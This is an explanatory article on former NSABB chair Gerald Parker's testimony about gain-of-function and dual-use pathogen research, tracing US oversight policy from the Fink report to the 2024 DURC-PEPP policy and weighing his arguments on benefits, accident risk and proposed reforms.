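# Gerald Parker on gain-of-function research and the oversight of dual-use biology

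## Who is Gerald Parker, and what is the dispute about?

Gerald W. Parker Jr. is an American veterinarian and former Army officer who has spent his career in biodefense, the protection of people, animals and crops against biological attack and dangerous outbreaks. He chaired the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on biological research open to misuse, and he testified to Congress in 2023 and 2024 on how the government should oversee such research. The dispute is about a small class of experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, to the point where it could start a pandemic. Some virologists say this work is needed to prepare for natural outbreaks that will happen anyway. Critics respond that an accident or deliberate misuse could cause the kind of disaster the research is meant to prevent.

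### From the Army's laboratory to the advisory board

Parker earned a veterinary degree in 1977 and a doctorate at Baylor College of Medicine in 1990, according to his Texas A&M University faculty profile, *Gerald Parker, Jr*. He served more than 26 years on active duty, mainly in military medical research, and commanded the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) at Fort Detrick, Maryland. USAMRIID is a high-containment laboratory, meaning one that works at biosafety level 3 or 4, the two highest. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) describes level 3 as suitable for agents that may cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled. Level 4 is for exotic agents that are frequently fatal and have no vaccine or treatment.

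In the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *Strengthening Biosafety and Biosecurity Standards* (2023), the transcript of an October hearing, a member asked how the US government could tell whether foreign laboratories that receive US money meet US standards. Parker replied that when he commanded USAMRIID, it paid some outside American laboratories for research, and he always sent a government biosafety officer to inspect them in detail, with follow-up visits later.

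Parker then spent about ten years as a senior civilian official in the Departments of Homeland Security, Health and Human Services (HHS), and Defense. At HHS he was the second-ranking official for preparedness and response, and oversaw the coordination of federal medical help after Hurricane Katrina and during the 2009 influenza pandemic. At Defense he was responsible for chemical and biological defense. He returned to HHS as an adviser from August 2020 to February 2021, during the COVID-19 response. He has therefore been responsible both for a laboratory where an accident could happen and for an office that needs vaccines during an outbreak, and he draws on both experiences in his testimony.

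Parker joined Texas A&M in 2013. He became associate dean for Global One Health ("One Health" is the study of how animal, environmental and human health affect each other) and director of what is now the university's Biosecurity and Pandemic Policy Center. He was chairing the NSABB by February 2022. In early 2025, CBS News reported that he would head the White House's pandemic office and that he had served under administrations of both parties.

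### Why "gain of function" is a confusing label

The Congressional Research Service defines a gain of function as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such mutations often arise in nature, and biologists also induce them on purpose. For example, researchers have altered bacteria to make human insulin, a gain of function that nobody in this dispute is worried about.

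At the 2023 hearing of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, Representative Raul Ruiz asked Parker what part gain-of-function research plays in preparing for pandemics. Parker first said that gain-of-function was "a very, very confusing term", because it names a common laboratory procedure that scientists can nearly always carry out safely under existing guidelines. His concern was an "exceedingly small" part of that work, which he calls "especially dangerous enhanced pathogen research", or enhanced-pathogen research for short.

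In *Statement for the Record*, his written testimony for the same hearing, Parker (2023) traced the confusion to 2014, when the White House halted funding for some of the dangerous work and called it "gain-of-function", the name of the ordinary procedure. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, a magazine history of the controversy, notes that virologists themselves apply the term loosely to a broad range of experiments, many of them low-risk.

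The Congressional Research Service warns that a ban on "gain-of-function research" may stop harmless work in health or bioenergy if Congress defines the term broadly, and may do very little if Congress defines it narrowly. Definitions have also complicated arguments about particular projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of HHS, funded a study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology using modified bat coronaviruses that could infect human cells. Some critics thought the government should have paused the study under the 2014 rules. Others replied that the original virus could also infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced its transmissibility. NIH reportedly concluded that the study fell outside the rules.

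Two official terms are more precise. The broader one is dual use research of concern, or DURC. The NSABB explains in its answers to common questions that much of biology is "dual use", meaning its results could serve good or bad ends. DURC is the small subset with the highest potential for misuse against public health or national security. Under the policies of 2012 and 2014, a project counted as DURC if it involved one of 15 listed pathogens or toxins and also fell into one of seven categories of experiment.

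The narrower term starts from what the organism could do. A White House official set out the definitions at a meeting that Parker chaired, recorded in minutes by the NSABB (2022). A potential pandemic pathogen has to meet both of these conditions:

- it is likely to be highly transmissible and capable of wide, uncontrollable spread among humans;
- it is likely to be highly virulent and to cause significant illness or death.

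An *enhanced* potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP) is one that results from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility, virulence or both. In 2024 the White House replaced ePPP with a somewhat wider term, pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP).

In *Statement for the Record*, written for a Senate hearing, Parker (2024) listed five names used over the years for the experiments of concern: DURC, gain of function, gain of function research of concern, ePPP, and DURC and PEPP together. He presents them almost as one thing that officials kept renaming, which is a little too simple because the terms cover different work. Research on a listed toxin can be DURC, although a toxin cannot pass from person to person. Under the older policies, a newly enhanced virus that was missing from the list of 15 was not DURC, regardless of what it could do.

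Biosafety is protection against accidents with pathogens, and biosecurity is protection against their theft or deliberate misuse. In the United States, general laboratory safety guidelines came first, in the 1970s and 1980s. The policies written specifically for dual-use research initially addressed misuse and were extended to accidents later.

### How US policy developed from 2004 to 2024

There were rules before 2004. NIH issued safety guidelines for genetic engineering in 1976, after scientists raised concerns about their own new technique. In the 1990s someone improperly ordered plague bacteria from a supplier, and officials could charge the person only with mail fraud. Congress responded with a law in 1996 and passed a stronger one after the anthrax letters of 2001. These laws led to the Federal Select Agent Program, which sets legally binding controls on who may hold and use a fixed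 list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Parker points out that the program does not cover research information, meaning what a scientist learns from a pathogen and then publishes.

That gap was the subject of the Fink report. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* describes how a committee under Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology met between April 2002 and January 2003 to look for ways to reduce the threat of biological warfare and bioterrorism without hindering the life sciences. The National Research Council published its findings in 2004. The committee identified seven kinds of experiment that it thought needed extra review and strict oversight, a list that people in the field came to call the "Seven Deadly Sins". They are experiments that would:

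- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change the range of species that a pathogen can infect;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- enable someone to turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The government created the NSABB in response. (Parker dates it to 2005; the Congressional Research Service cites a charter of March 2004, and the board first met in June 2005.) In 2007 the board proposed a system for overseeing dual-use research. Parker says the government did nothing with the proposal until a scandal forced it to act in 2012.

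The scandal was about two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, that had produced strains of H5N1 avian influenza that could pass through the air between mammals. H5N1 did not spread easily among people, but it had killed an estimated 60 percent of known human patients. Both teams had NIH money and wanted to publish. Arms-control and security specialists feared that the papers would serve as instructions for terrorists or hostile states. The NSABB first recommended publication with some details removed. When that compromise proved unworkable, its members met again in Bethesda, Maryland, in early 2012 to choose between full publication and none. According to Undark, a foreign government considered one of the drafts too risky to post or email. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the work, argued for publication, and the board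 voted to publish both papers.

The White House issued the first DURC policy that same year, requiring federal agencies to look for DURC in the research they funded and to reduce the risks. A companion policy in 2014 required the same of universities and other institutions. Parker accurately calls both policies security focused, since their purpose was to keep useful knowledge away from people who would misuse it.

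A series of accidents led to the next step. In June 2014 dozens of workers at a laboratory of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to anthrax. On July 1 staff found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storeroom on the NIH campus, and then news broke that the CDC had shipped out a dangerous flu virus by mistake. In July about 20 people, most of them academics, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called for a proper assessment of the risks and benefits of experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens. Hundreds of scientists signed their statement, while hundreds signed a rival one that expressed confidence in existing safety standards.

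In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause might cover. In his testimony, Parker links the pause to the laboratory accidents. The Congressional Research Service also cites the lingering argument over the H5N1 papers, and says the accidents were unrelated to those studies. That explanation seems more complete. Although the accidents involved mishandled anthrax and forgotten smallpox vials rather than enhanced viruses, they made it harder to trust laboratories to contain an enhanced virus.

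During the pause, the government asked the NSABB how to judge such research. The board answered in May 2016 that only a very small subset needed extra scrutiny, and that this subset could continue under restrictions. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and in December HHS adopted the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework. The framework requires a department-level review before HHS funds research expected to create, transfer or use an ePPP. The pause then ended. Officials had also dropped the phrase "gain of function" from the rules, but people kept using it in the public debate.

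In January 2020, just as COVID-19 arrived, the government asked the NSABB to evaluate these policies and advise on how much the public should learn about ePPP research. The board's members then had to turn to the pandemic, and they did not meet again until February 28, 2022, in a video session that Parker opened. There Lawrence Tabak, acting director of NIH, widened the task to cover the scope and effectiveness of the DURC policies and the P3CO framework together. A National Security Council official told the board that COVID-19 had shown how devastating a biological event could be, and that President Biden had ordered a review of biological risks on his first day in office. Parker adds a reason the officials did not give, which is that the dispute over the virus's origin had by then "supercharged" the debate.

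Parker also co-chaired the working group on the P3CO framework, according to Texas A&M University's *VMBS FY22 Annual Report*. The board delivered its recommendations in March 2023. The White House then collected comments from scientists and safety professionals, and issued the DURC-PEPP policy on May 6, 2024. The policy was to replace the DURC policies and the P3CO guidance with one set of rules from May 2025. According to Parker, the board's report influenced the policy, as did the 2022 National Biodefense Strategy and a pandemic-preparedness law that Congress passed the same year.

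### What the NSABB can and cannot do

The NSABB offers "technical advice, guidance, or recommendations" on the safety and security of biomedical research, according to the charter on its official NIH page, *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*. It cannot make policy, fund or stop a project, or penalize a laboratory. The secretary of HHS appoints its members, including up to 25 voting members, and picks the chair. An NIH employee calls the meetings and approves every agenda. The charter puts the yearly cost at $147,127, not counting staff support.

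Parker kept to these limits as chair. At the 2022 meeting, board member Pamela Silver asked whether the board would examine how individual dual-use grants had been approved. Parker told her that the NSABB would look at policies "writ large" and did not need to examine individual grants. The board can take up specific cases, as it did in 2012 when it voted on two manuscripts, but that vote was also advisory.

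The influence of such advice depends on who receives it. A policy followed the board's 2007 report after five years, its 2016 report after about eight months, and its 2023 report after fourteen months. In the summer of 2014, with the laboratory accidents in the news, the longest-serving members received unexpected emails dismissing them. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who testified beside Parker in July 2024, praised his work as chair but said that Parker reported to a department whose research he was supposed to oversee. "They can dismiss him or ignore him as they please," Esvelt says in the published transcript, *Risky Research* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2025).

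Parker did not speak for the board at either hearing. He told the House that his views were his own and did not represent any employer or advisory board, and he named the NSABB in the disclaimer in his written statement to the Senate. His views overlap a good deal with the board's, since he helped write its 2023 report and urged Congress to see it carried out. But his own proposal that Congress create a single oversight authority, independent of the agencies that fund research, does not appear among the board's 2023 recommendations as he summarized them for the House.

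## How does Parker weigh the benefits of this research against its risks?

Parker supports most research on dangerous pathogens, but he doubts the value of the small part that could produce a pandemic virus. He wants scientists who propose such work to show that the benefit is large, that no safer experiment would answer their question, and that they can control the risk. He does not ask Congress to ban it. Whether these demands are reasonable depends on what the work has achieved and how likely a serious accident is, and the evidence on both is thin.

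### Most pathogen research, and the exception

In his 2023 testimony, Parker calls research on hazardous pathogens essential for understanding them and for developing vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. He says scientists also need high-containment laboratories to investigate new diseases quickly. He told the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic that Operation Warp Speed, the US program that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines, could develop them in 11 months because of earlier investment in infectious-disease research, vaccine technology and regulatory science. In his view, the United States was still unprepared for COVID-19 but would have been much worse off without that investment. He does not claim that enhanced viruses contributed to the vaccines, so the example supports pathogen research in general rather than the disputed experiments.

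Parker also thinks scientists can do almost all of this work safely if everyone in the laboratory follows the guidelines and reports mistakes, including near misses.

Enhanced-pathogen research is his exception because a single failure could do so much harm. Someone who catches an ordinary laboratory pathogen may become ill and perhaps infect a few others. Someone who catches a virus altered to spread easily could start a pandemic, and Parker points out that laboratories often recognize an infection only days or weeks after the exposure. He therefore wants this research to meet conditions that other research does not. The wording varies between his 2023 and 2024 testimony, but there are five:

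- the expected benefit is compelling, and the scientists can justify it objectively;
- they have verified that no safer experiment could answer the question;
- they can show that they will reduce the risks;
- strict oversight continues while the work is under way;
- the public can find out about the work, and local health authorities are involved.

Parker says these conditions are not meant to stop research that has a compelling justification. In the same testimony, he also says the government should limit this kind of research as well as regulate it. The two statements are compatible if few proposals would meet the conditions, as he seems to expect.

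### What has the research produced?

At the October 2023 hearing of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, its chairman, Brad Wenstrup, asked what good had come from dual-use research in the past decade, particularly from gain-of-function work and chimeras (viruses assembled from parts of different viruses). Parker first addressed dual-use research in general and said that most of it improves health, agriculture and the economy. Wenstrup asked again what good could come from research that can also lead to a bioweapon.

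Parker then said that people should be very careful not to exaggerate the benefits of enhanced-pathogen research. He said it might advance basic science, and he did not rule out that someone could propose a worthwhile experiment. He named no vaccine, drug or public-health measure that had come from it.

He was blunter with Representative Ruiz a few minutes later, saying that in his opinion the research had not contributed significantly to pandemic preparedness. He recalled that when he was a senior preparedness official at HHS, such studies did not affect any of the office's decisions on vaccine development. This is useful first-hand evidence, because that office includes the agency that pays for vaccines against pandemic threats. But he did not say which studies he meant or when they appeared. And a finding can help people who track viruses in the wild, or lead to better research later,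 without changing what the government buys.

### The vaccine argument

Supporters of the research often say it could show how an animal virus might begin to spread among people, so that developers could prepare a vaccine before that happened. Parker replied in 2024 that such a vaccine candidate is unlikely to get beyond early research unless a natural pandemic virus follows exactly the same evolutionary path as the laboratory one. He thinks that is improbable, and the experiments add risks of their own.

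Fauci and Collins, with their NIH colleague Gary Nabel, had made the case for the research in a December 2011 *Washington Post* article, *A flu virus risk worth taking*, during the dispute over the H5N1 papers. They argued that knowing which mutations let the virus spread between mammals would give health officials warning signs to look for in wild viruses. That knowledge could also help manufacturers start on a vaccine early and reveal targets for new antiviral drugs. The three conceded that a dangerous flu virus could arise in ways that laboratory studies did not predict.

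That concession is close to Parker's objection, which is strongest against the claim about vaccines. The COVID-19 vaccines also support his objection, since developers designed them for a virus that was already spreading. If developers can respond quickly once a virus appears, an uncertain prediction is less useful. However, "exactly the same path" is too strict a requirement. A vaccine has to match the parts of a virus that the immune system recognizes, and two viruses could evolve similar parts in different ways.

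His objection has less force against the other two benefits. Mutations found in the laboratory can serve as warning signs if a wild virus acquires some of them, even if the rest of its evolution is different. A drug may work on many strains if it attacks a part of the virus that rarely changes. Still, health officials could be falsely reassured if they watched for the laboratory's mutations and wild viruses acquired different ones. Parker accepts that the experiments may reveal how a bat virus becomes a human virus, but he questions whether that knowledge is worth the danger when other methods might provide much of it.

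In *Virology under the microscope* (2023), Felicia Goodrum and a large group of fellow virologists offered a broader defense of gain-of-function methods as a normal part of virology, and described the oversight that already applied to them. They also complained that critics were confusing fair questions about laboratory safety with uncertainty over where COVID-19 came from. Parker agrees that the methods are routine, but he cites the article as an example of how scientists who do the dangerous work, and their supporters, resist extra oversight. Gain-of-function methods are useful in general, but whether it is worth making a virus capable of causing a pandemic has to be argued for each experiment.

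Parker finds a further difficulty for the NIH officials' case in an article Fauci wrote in 2012. Fauci acknowledged that others could deliberately repeat such experiments, and could do so carelessly in laboratories without strong safety controls. Health officials can use a list of dangerous mutations only if someone shares it with them, and sharing it widely also makes the experiment easier to copy.

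Parker wants funding agencies to encourage safer alternatives and pay for them first. He believes that these could settle many of the basic questions, but he doesn't work through an example in either of his written statements, which leaves the most practical part of his argument undeveloped. Scientists can use safer methods such as studying a weakened virus, or parts of a virus that cannot reproduce. The results may not hold for the complete virus, though, and a scientist could reasonably say that the safer experiment answers a slightly different question.

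### How often do accidents happen?

Parker told Congress that laboratory accidents are more frequent than the public realizes. In 2019, he said, the Federal Select Agent Program received 219 reports of possible exposures or releases, and 1,076 people were sent for medical assessment, but nobody became ill.

The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2019 confirms all three figures. It also has a breakdown that Parker left out, and the program's report for 2024 has a similar one.

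| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of a release | 219 | 273 |
| From registered institutions | 92 | 83 |
| From unregistered laboratories | 127 | 190 |
| People given occupational health services | 1,076 | 945 |
| Of these, at registered institutions | 166 | 69 |
| Resulting illnesses | 0 | 0 |

"Release" here covers a worker's exposure to an agent as well as an agent's escape past the primary barrier, such as a safety cabinet, even if it never leaves the building. In 24 of the 2019 cases, the program agreed that there was little or no risk that anyone had been exposed.

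The unregistered laboratories include clinical and diagnostic ones, which do not need to register but may come across a listed pathogen in a patient's sample. A technician might handle the sample on an open bench and learn afterward what was in it. About 85 percent of the 1,076 people were at unregistered laboratories. Parker's figures are accurate, but they mostly do not describe accidents in laboratories licensed to study these agents. The 247 registered institutions, with 8,360 people approved to handle the agents, sent in 92 reports that year. Their most common problem was with protective equipment.

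In 2023, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, one worker became ill after an exposure but infected nobody else. Since the program began in 2003, work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no reported illness among the general public.

For an accident to cause a pandemic, it would have to infect someone, the infection would have to get past the laboratory's checks, and the pathogen would have to spread faster than health officials could contain it. The program's figures mainly concern the first step, and even there they leave the risk uncertain. If each of the 166 people at registered institutions had the same independent 1.8 percent chance of becoming ill, there would still be about a 1-in-20 probability that none of them would. Some may also have avoided illness because they received preventive treatment.

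The figures are even less informative about the later steps. Institutions most often register for agents such as *Brucella* bacteria and anthrax, which rarely spread between people. An enhanced virus is dangerous because it spreads easily between people, so a good record with anthrax is weak evidence that a laboratory could contain such a virus. The figures would not include a pathogen outside the program's list.

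Hundreds of incident reports with almost no illness could reassure someone who trusts laboratories, but Parker can cite the same reports as evidence of risk. He says accidents are "rarely a threat to public health, until they are," though he acknowledges that most incidents are minor and that US laboratories are able to report them promptly.

Individual cases are more relevant than the totals. Parker mentions an equipment failure during work on an enhanced influenza virus that HHS had approved under the P3CO framework, and he describes the oversight and reporting of the incident as confusing. In his opening statement to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, Wenstrup listed older escapes, including smallpox from a British laboratory in 1978 and SARS from China's disease-control center in 2004. Dangerous viruses have therefore escaped from laboratories, but nobody can calculate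 from a handful of cases how often an enhanced virus would escape or what would happen next.

Parker names several common causes of accidents: people ignore guidelines, equipment or buildings fail, workers make mistakes, needles or animals break the skin, and managers do not put safety first. He also names "unchecked academic egos." Better equipment would fix only some of these problems, which may be why he so strongly stresses leadership and a workplace where people can admit errors.

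### Why laboratories abroad worry him more

Parker told the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic that he was more concerned about the worldwide growth of high-containment laboratories and easily available dual-use technology than about accidents in the United States. COVID-19 had led many countries to plan new laboratories. These are expensive to build, and Parker thinks they are even more expensive to run, a cost that governments and universities often consider too late.

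He also worries about secrecy. In autocratic countries, he argues, staff and local officials may be afraid to report a mistake, and national leaders who hear of one will protect the state first. Since no international system exists for reporting laboratory accidents, outsiders might not learn that a pathogen had escaped until people were already ill.

Parker says he has no direct experience of high-containment laboratories in China. His evidence is a 2019 article by a former director of the level 4 laboratory at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, who reported neglected maintenance, too few safety specialists and weak enforcement of the rules. Some Chinese level 3 laboratories had almost no operating money, or none. This is good evidence of poor conditions, especially because it comes from an insider, but it does not include an accident rate. Parker's claim that the danger is greater abroad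 is therefore plausible but not quantified, and the secrecy he describes would make the danger hard to measure. He also says that executives in the United States often underestimate what their laboratories need.

### A risk the public did not agree to

Parker also argues on moral grounds that enhanced-pathogen research could harm every American if it raises the risk of a pandemic. Most Americans have not heard about that risk and none have consented to it, although their taxes often pay for the work. Because diseases cross borders, he says, people in other countries have a legitimate interest in protection too. He wants officials to weigh all these people's interests against the concerns of the few scientists and institutions that do the research.

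Taken literally, the argument would rule out too much. Volunteers in a drug trial can each refuse to take part, but no one could ask eight billion people for permission to do an experiment. Governments allow power stations, air travel and many other things that put bystanders at some risk without asking each of them. If the research would help to stop a natural pandemic, refusing to do it also exposes people to a risk they did not choose.

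The argument is more convincing as a claim about who should decide. Scientists who propose an experiment may gain knowledge, grants and publications from it, while strangers share the danger. That is a good reason to give the decision to someone with less at stake, and to expect the scientists to prove their case. In an interview for Texas A&M Today's *Where Did COVID-19 Come From*, Parker said that the public needs "a voice in these decisions." That voice would mean little unless people heard about an experiment before it began. Parker criticizes the 2024 DURC-PEPP policy because its annual public report would come out after the government had reviewed the projects. But some details that would help citizens judge an experiment could also help someone repeat it, which limits how much can be made public. People outside the United States would have no vote in any case.

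### Can his conditions work without an agreed standard?

Parker admitted in July 2024 that there was no agreed standard for weighing the risks of this research against its benefits, even though people had recognized the gap for more than a decade. The admission is serious because he wants the benefits to be "compelling." In 2016, the NSABB considered it essential that agencies quantify both risks and benefits before deciding. But the P3CO framework did not include a standard for doing so, and the board asked for one again in 2023.

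Some of Parker's conditions don't require anyone to estimate the value of the research. Reviewers can reject a dangerous experiment if a safer one would answer the same question equally well. They can also turn down a laboratory that is plainly unfit. When a member of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic asked Parker whether he would fund a laboratory that was short of trained staff and operating at a low biosafety level, he said no. Inspectors can check whether oversight is continuing and whether the public has been told.

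The difficult case is a well-run laboratory with a question that only a dangerous experiment can fully answer. Reviewers would need estimates like the following, which are invented for illustration. Suppose a natural pandemic has a 2 percent chance of starting in any year, and the research would reduce the harm from one by 1 percent. If a laboratory-made pandemic would be just as bad, the research does more good than harm only if its chance of causing one is below 1 in 5,000 a year. If the research would reduce the harm by only 0.01 percent, the limit falls to 1 in 500,000.

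Nobody has reliable figures for either the benefit or the accident risk. Fauci and his colleagues expected a substantial benefit, while Parker expects very little, so they could disagree about an experiment even if they agreed on how safe the laboratory was. The benefits of basic research are especially hard to estimate because its uses often become clear only years later, as with the long-term research behind the COVID-19 vaccines, which Parker praises. A strict demand for a compelling benefit could therefore exclude work whose value nobody can yet see.

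Parker would presumably reply that most basic research cannot start a pandemic, so it makes sense to require more certainty about the few experiments that could. Putting the burden of proof on the scientists means that an experiment should not go ahead when reviewers cannot tell whether it is worth the risk. But it does not specify how much proof is enough, so two careful review boards could apply all five conditions to the same proposal and reach opposite decisions.

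## What does Parker say US oversight lacks, and what would he put in its place?

Parker thinks the United States has plenty of rules for dangerous biology but nobody in charge of them. He wants Congress to fill the gaps in the rules, pay for laboratory safety directly, and create an independent authority to oversee the riskiest work. His criticisms of the existing system are mostly well supported. He has said less about what the new authority would cost and how it would affect ordinary research.

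### Rules that depend on who pays

Parker told the Senate in 2024 that the rules for a project depend on who funds it, which pathogen it involves, what the scientists do to it, and what level of containment the work needs. He says this patchwork arose because rules were added piecemeal over 50 years.

Suppose two laboratories plan the same experiment on a virus that is not on the Federal Select Agent Program's list. The first has an NIH grant, so it must follow NIH's safety guidelines and may need extra review. The second belongs to a company with no federal money, so the guidelines are voluntary. If the virus were on the list, both laboratories would have to register, accept inspections and put their staff through FBI security checks. But Parker says many hazardous pathogens outside the list spread more easily than those on it.

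The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) confirms that only the Federal Select Agent Program has legally enforceable penalties. Other rules are binding mainly as conditions of federal grants, and an institution that breaks them risks losing its funding. Parker says agencies rarely use that threat. He points out that HHS took more than three years to acknowledge publicly that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had failed to comply with its funding terms.

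The gap in oversight of private research could be large. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens may take place in the private sector. Nobody knows how much of that work would count as DURC or enhanced-pathogen research.

Parker also sees a conflict of interest. The agencies that fund research also oversee its safety, although people judge them by scientific progress and publications. Universities have a similar problem, because they usually pay for biosafety out of general overhead, where it competes with other needs. No senior federal official is accountable for biosafety and biosecurity as a whole. The government cannot count the country's biosafety level 2 and 3 laboratories, apart from those registered with the Federal Select Agent Program.

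### Why only three projects reached department-level review

The P3CO framework was supposed to catch the most dangerous proposals before they received money. From 2017 to 2019, funding officials referred only three projects to HHS for the extra review. HHS was the only department to adopt such a framework, although the White House guidance was meant for every department that funded this kind of work.

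Parker blames the way the government introduced the framework. The document was six pages long, and it came without:

- an order telling agencies how to carry it out;
- detailed guidelines for scientists, institutions and funders;
- timelines and expectations for continuing review;
- public criteria for deciding which projects to refer;
- expectations about what to tell the public;
- money or staff.

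Parker says these omissions "may partially explain" why there were only three referrals. His caution is sensible, since he told the House in 2023 that nobody knew how many projects officials should have referred. He also calls enhanced-pathogen research an exceedingly small field, so the low number does not prove that officials missed anything.

The referral process is better evidence of a fault. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official who sat on the P3CO review committee, explained it at the 2024 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The part of NIH that was funding a project decided, probably at staff level, whether the framework applied. The committee could examine only the projects sent to it. Better guidelines might have helped the staff decide correctly, but the staff would still have been judging research that their own institute wanted to fund.

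### What the NSABB recommended in 2023

The NSABB's report of March 2023 made 12 recommendations, and Parker summarized nine of them for the House. The board wanted the government to:

- combine the oversight of DURC and enhanced-pathogen research;
- widen the definition of research that needs department-level review, and remove unnecessary blanket exemptions;
- judge research by what the resulting organism could do, without relying on a list of pathogens;
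- give institutions specific duties, along with money and technical help;
- provide full guidance and a standard for weighing risks against benefits;
- publish a summary of the main reasons for funding decisions;
- apply the rules to every federal department, to privately funded enhanced-pathogen research in the United States, and to research that the US government funds abroad.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense specialist at George Mason University, said the proposals would be "a major overhaul" if the government followed their spirit. But he thought the White House should go further and create an independent agency, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Expert Panel Votes for Stricter Rules on Risky Virus Research* (2023). Parker has also supported an independent agency when speaking for himself.

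The White House adopted much of the board's advice in the DURC-PEPP policy of May 2024, but the policy still relied on lists. For DURC, it replaced the list of 15 agents with a longer one that included all 68 on the Federal Select Agent Program's list and many other dangerous pathogens. It also left out most privately funded work, because covering it would need a new law.

### One virus under two definitions

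The change in definitions matters most for a virus that spreads easily but kills few of the people it infects. Scientists might, for example, alter an animal virus so that it passes readily between people, keeps many of them in bed for a week and kills 3 in every 1,000. If it escaped and infected 100 million people, it would kill 300,000. These numbers are invented, but COVID-19 showed that a virus can cause a disaster without killing a large share of the people it infects.

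| | 2017 definition | 2024 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Does it spread widely enough? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the disease severe enough? | Probably not, since the virus must be "highly virulent" | Yes, since moderate disease is enough |
| Department-level review? | Probably not | Yes |

A reviewer using the 2017 definition could decide that a death rate of 0.3 percent did not make the virus highly virulent. The experiment would then not get the extra review, no matter how many people the virus might infect.

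The 2024 definition of a PEPP covers a pathogen that is likely to spread uncontrollably and cause "moderate to severe disease and/or mortality." The pathogen must also result from an experiment that makes it more transmissible, more virulent or better able to evade immunity, and it must pose a significant threat to public health, health services or national security. The imaginary virus meets all these conditions. It does not matter that the original animal virus was harmless to people. An unaltered virus from nature would not be a PEPP, even if it were just as dangerous.

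Parker called this expansion "significant but necessary." It makes the boundary harder to find, though, because people can disagree about what counts as moderate disease. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes an October 2024 workshop where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed the policy. One participant found the 2017 definitions "more clear-cut." Others wondered why the common cold would not count as a pandemic.

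### Parker's verdict on the DURC-PEPP policy

Parker supported the new policy and called it a significant step forward. Besides the wider definitions, he liked its 85-page implementation guide, its training requirements and its penalties for scientists and institutions that broke the rules. He also approved of ending the blanket exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance.

Under the policy, the lead scientist first decided whether a project might be covered, and had to pause any covered work already under way. A committee at the institution then checked that decision, weighed the risks and benefits, and wrote a plan to reduce the risks. The funding agency reviewed the committee's work. If the project could produce a PEPP, a department-level board reviewed it too, and a senior official made the final decision.

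Parker worried about the first step, because it was unclear to him whether anyone would notice a covered project if the scientist did not flag it. An agency could ask questions only about projects it knew existed. A participant in the workshop that Gillum and colleagues studied similarly predicted that scientists would become "wordsmiths" who described their research in ways that avoided review.

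Parker's second complaint was that the policy gave universities new duties but no money to carry them out. "Unfunded mandates often fail," he warned. Workshop participants made the same complaint. They were not a neutral sample, since the organizers had invited them through professional networks and many would have had to do the extra work, but they were also the people best placed to know whether the policy was workable.

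They disagreed with Parker about its clarity. He thought the implementation guide's examples and explanations would help institutions comply. But five months after the guide came out, some participants still could not tell what a risk-reduction plan should contain or who would judge it, and they asked for real cases. Parker expected universities to need a lot of help, but he seems to have underestimated how confusing the text was for the people who had to apply it.

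He also said that the policy did not require laboratories to report accidents involving PEPPs, and that it did not define the role of biosafety officers, whom he calls the last line of defense. It also weakened a safeguard in the 2014 policy, which had covered relevant privately funded projects at any institution that received federal research money. The new policy only asked such institutions to confirm that they applied the same internal controls.

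Finally, the policy was not law, and the departments that funded research would still enforce it. The Congressional Research Service notes one protection, that members of a department-level board could not report directly to the head of the office funding the project. That is better than letting the office review itself, but the board would still belong to the same department. These arrangements were never tested, because a presidential order overtook the policy in May 2025, just before it was due to take effect.

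### Learning from accidents, and telling the public

Parker would model accident reporting on aviation. US airlines must report certain incidents, and aviation workers can also report mistakes voluntarily without being blamed. Parker credits this system with helping to make flying safer. He wants a confidential, anonymous version for people who work with hazardous pathogens, with no liability except for criminal negligence, fraud or deliberate misconduct.

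The system would include near misses, such as a torn glove that someone notices before touching a sample, because they can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. Existing reports are hard to use to find such weaknesses because the Federal Select Agent Program publishes mainly totals, including the accident figures Parker cites. Wolinetz, who is more wary of new restrictions than Parker, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that she also wanted a non-punitive system modeled on aviation's.

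Anonymous reports would not be enough in an emergency. If a worker may have caught an enhanced virus, doctors need to know the worker's identity and contacts. A workable system would therefore also need to require reports of serious incidents, as aviation does. Parker asked Congress in 2023 to make incident reporting mandatory, but his 2024 recommendations describe only the confidential system.

He would also have the government keep a register of every level 3 and level 4 laboratory, and of institutions that work with agents covered by the DURC-PEPP policy. Level 2 laboratories are much more common and handle less dangerous material, so he suggests a simpler or voluntary register for them.

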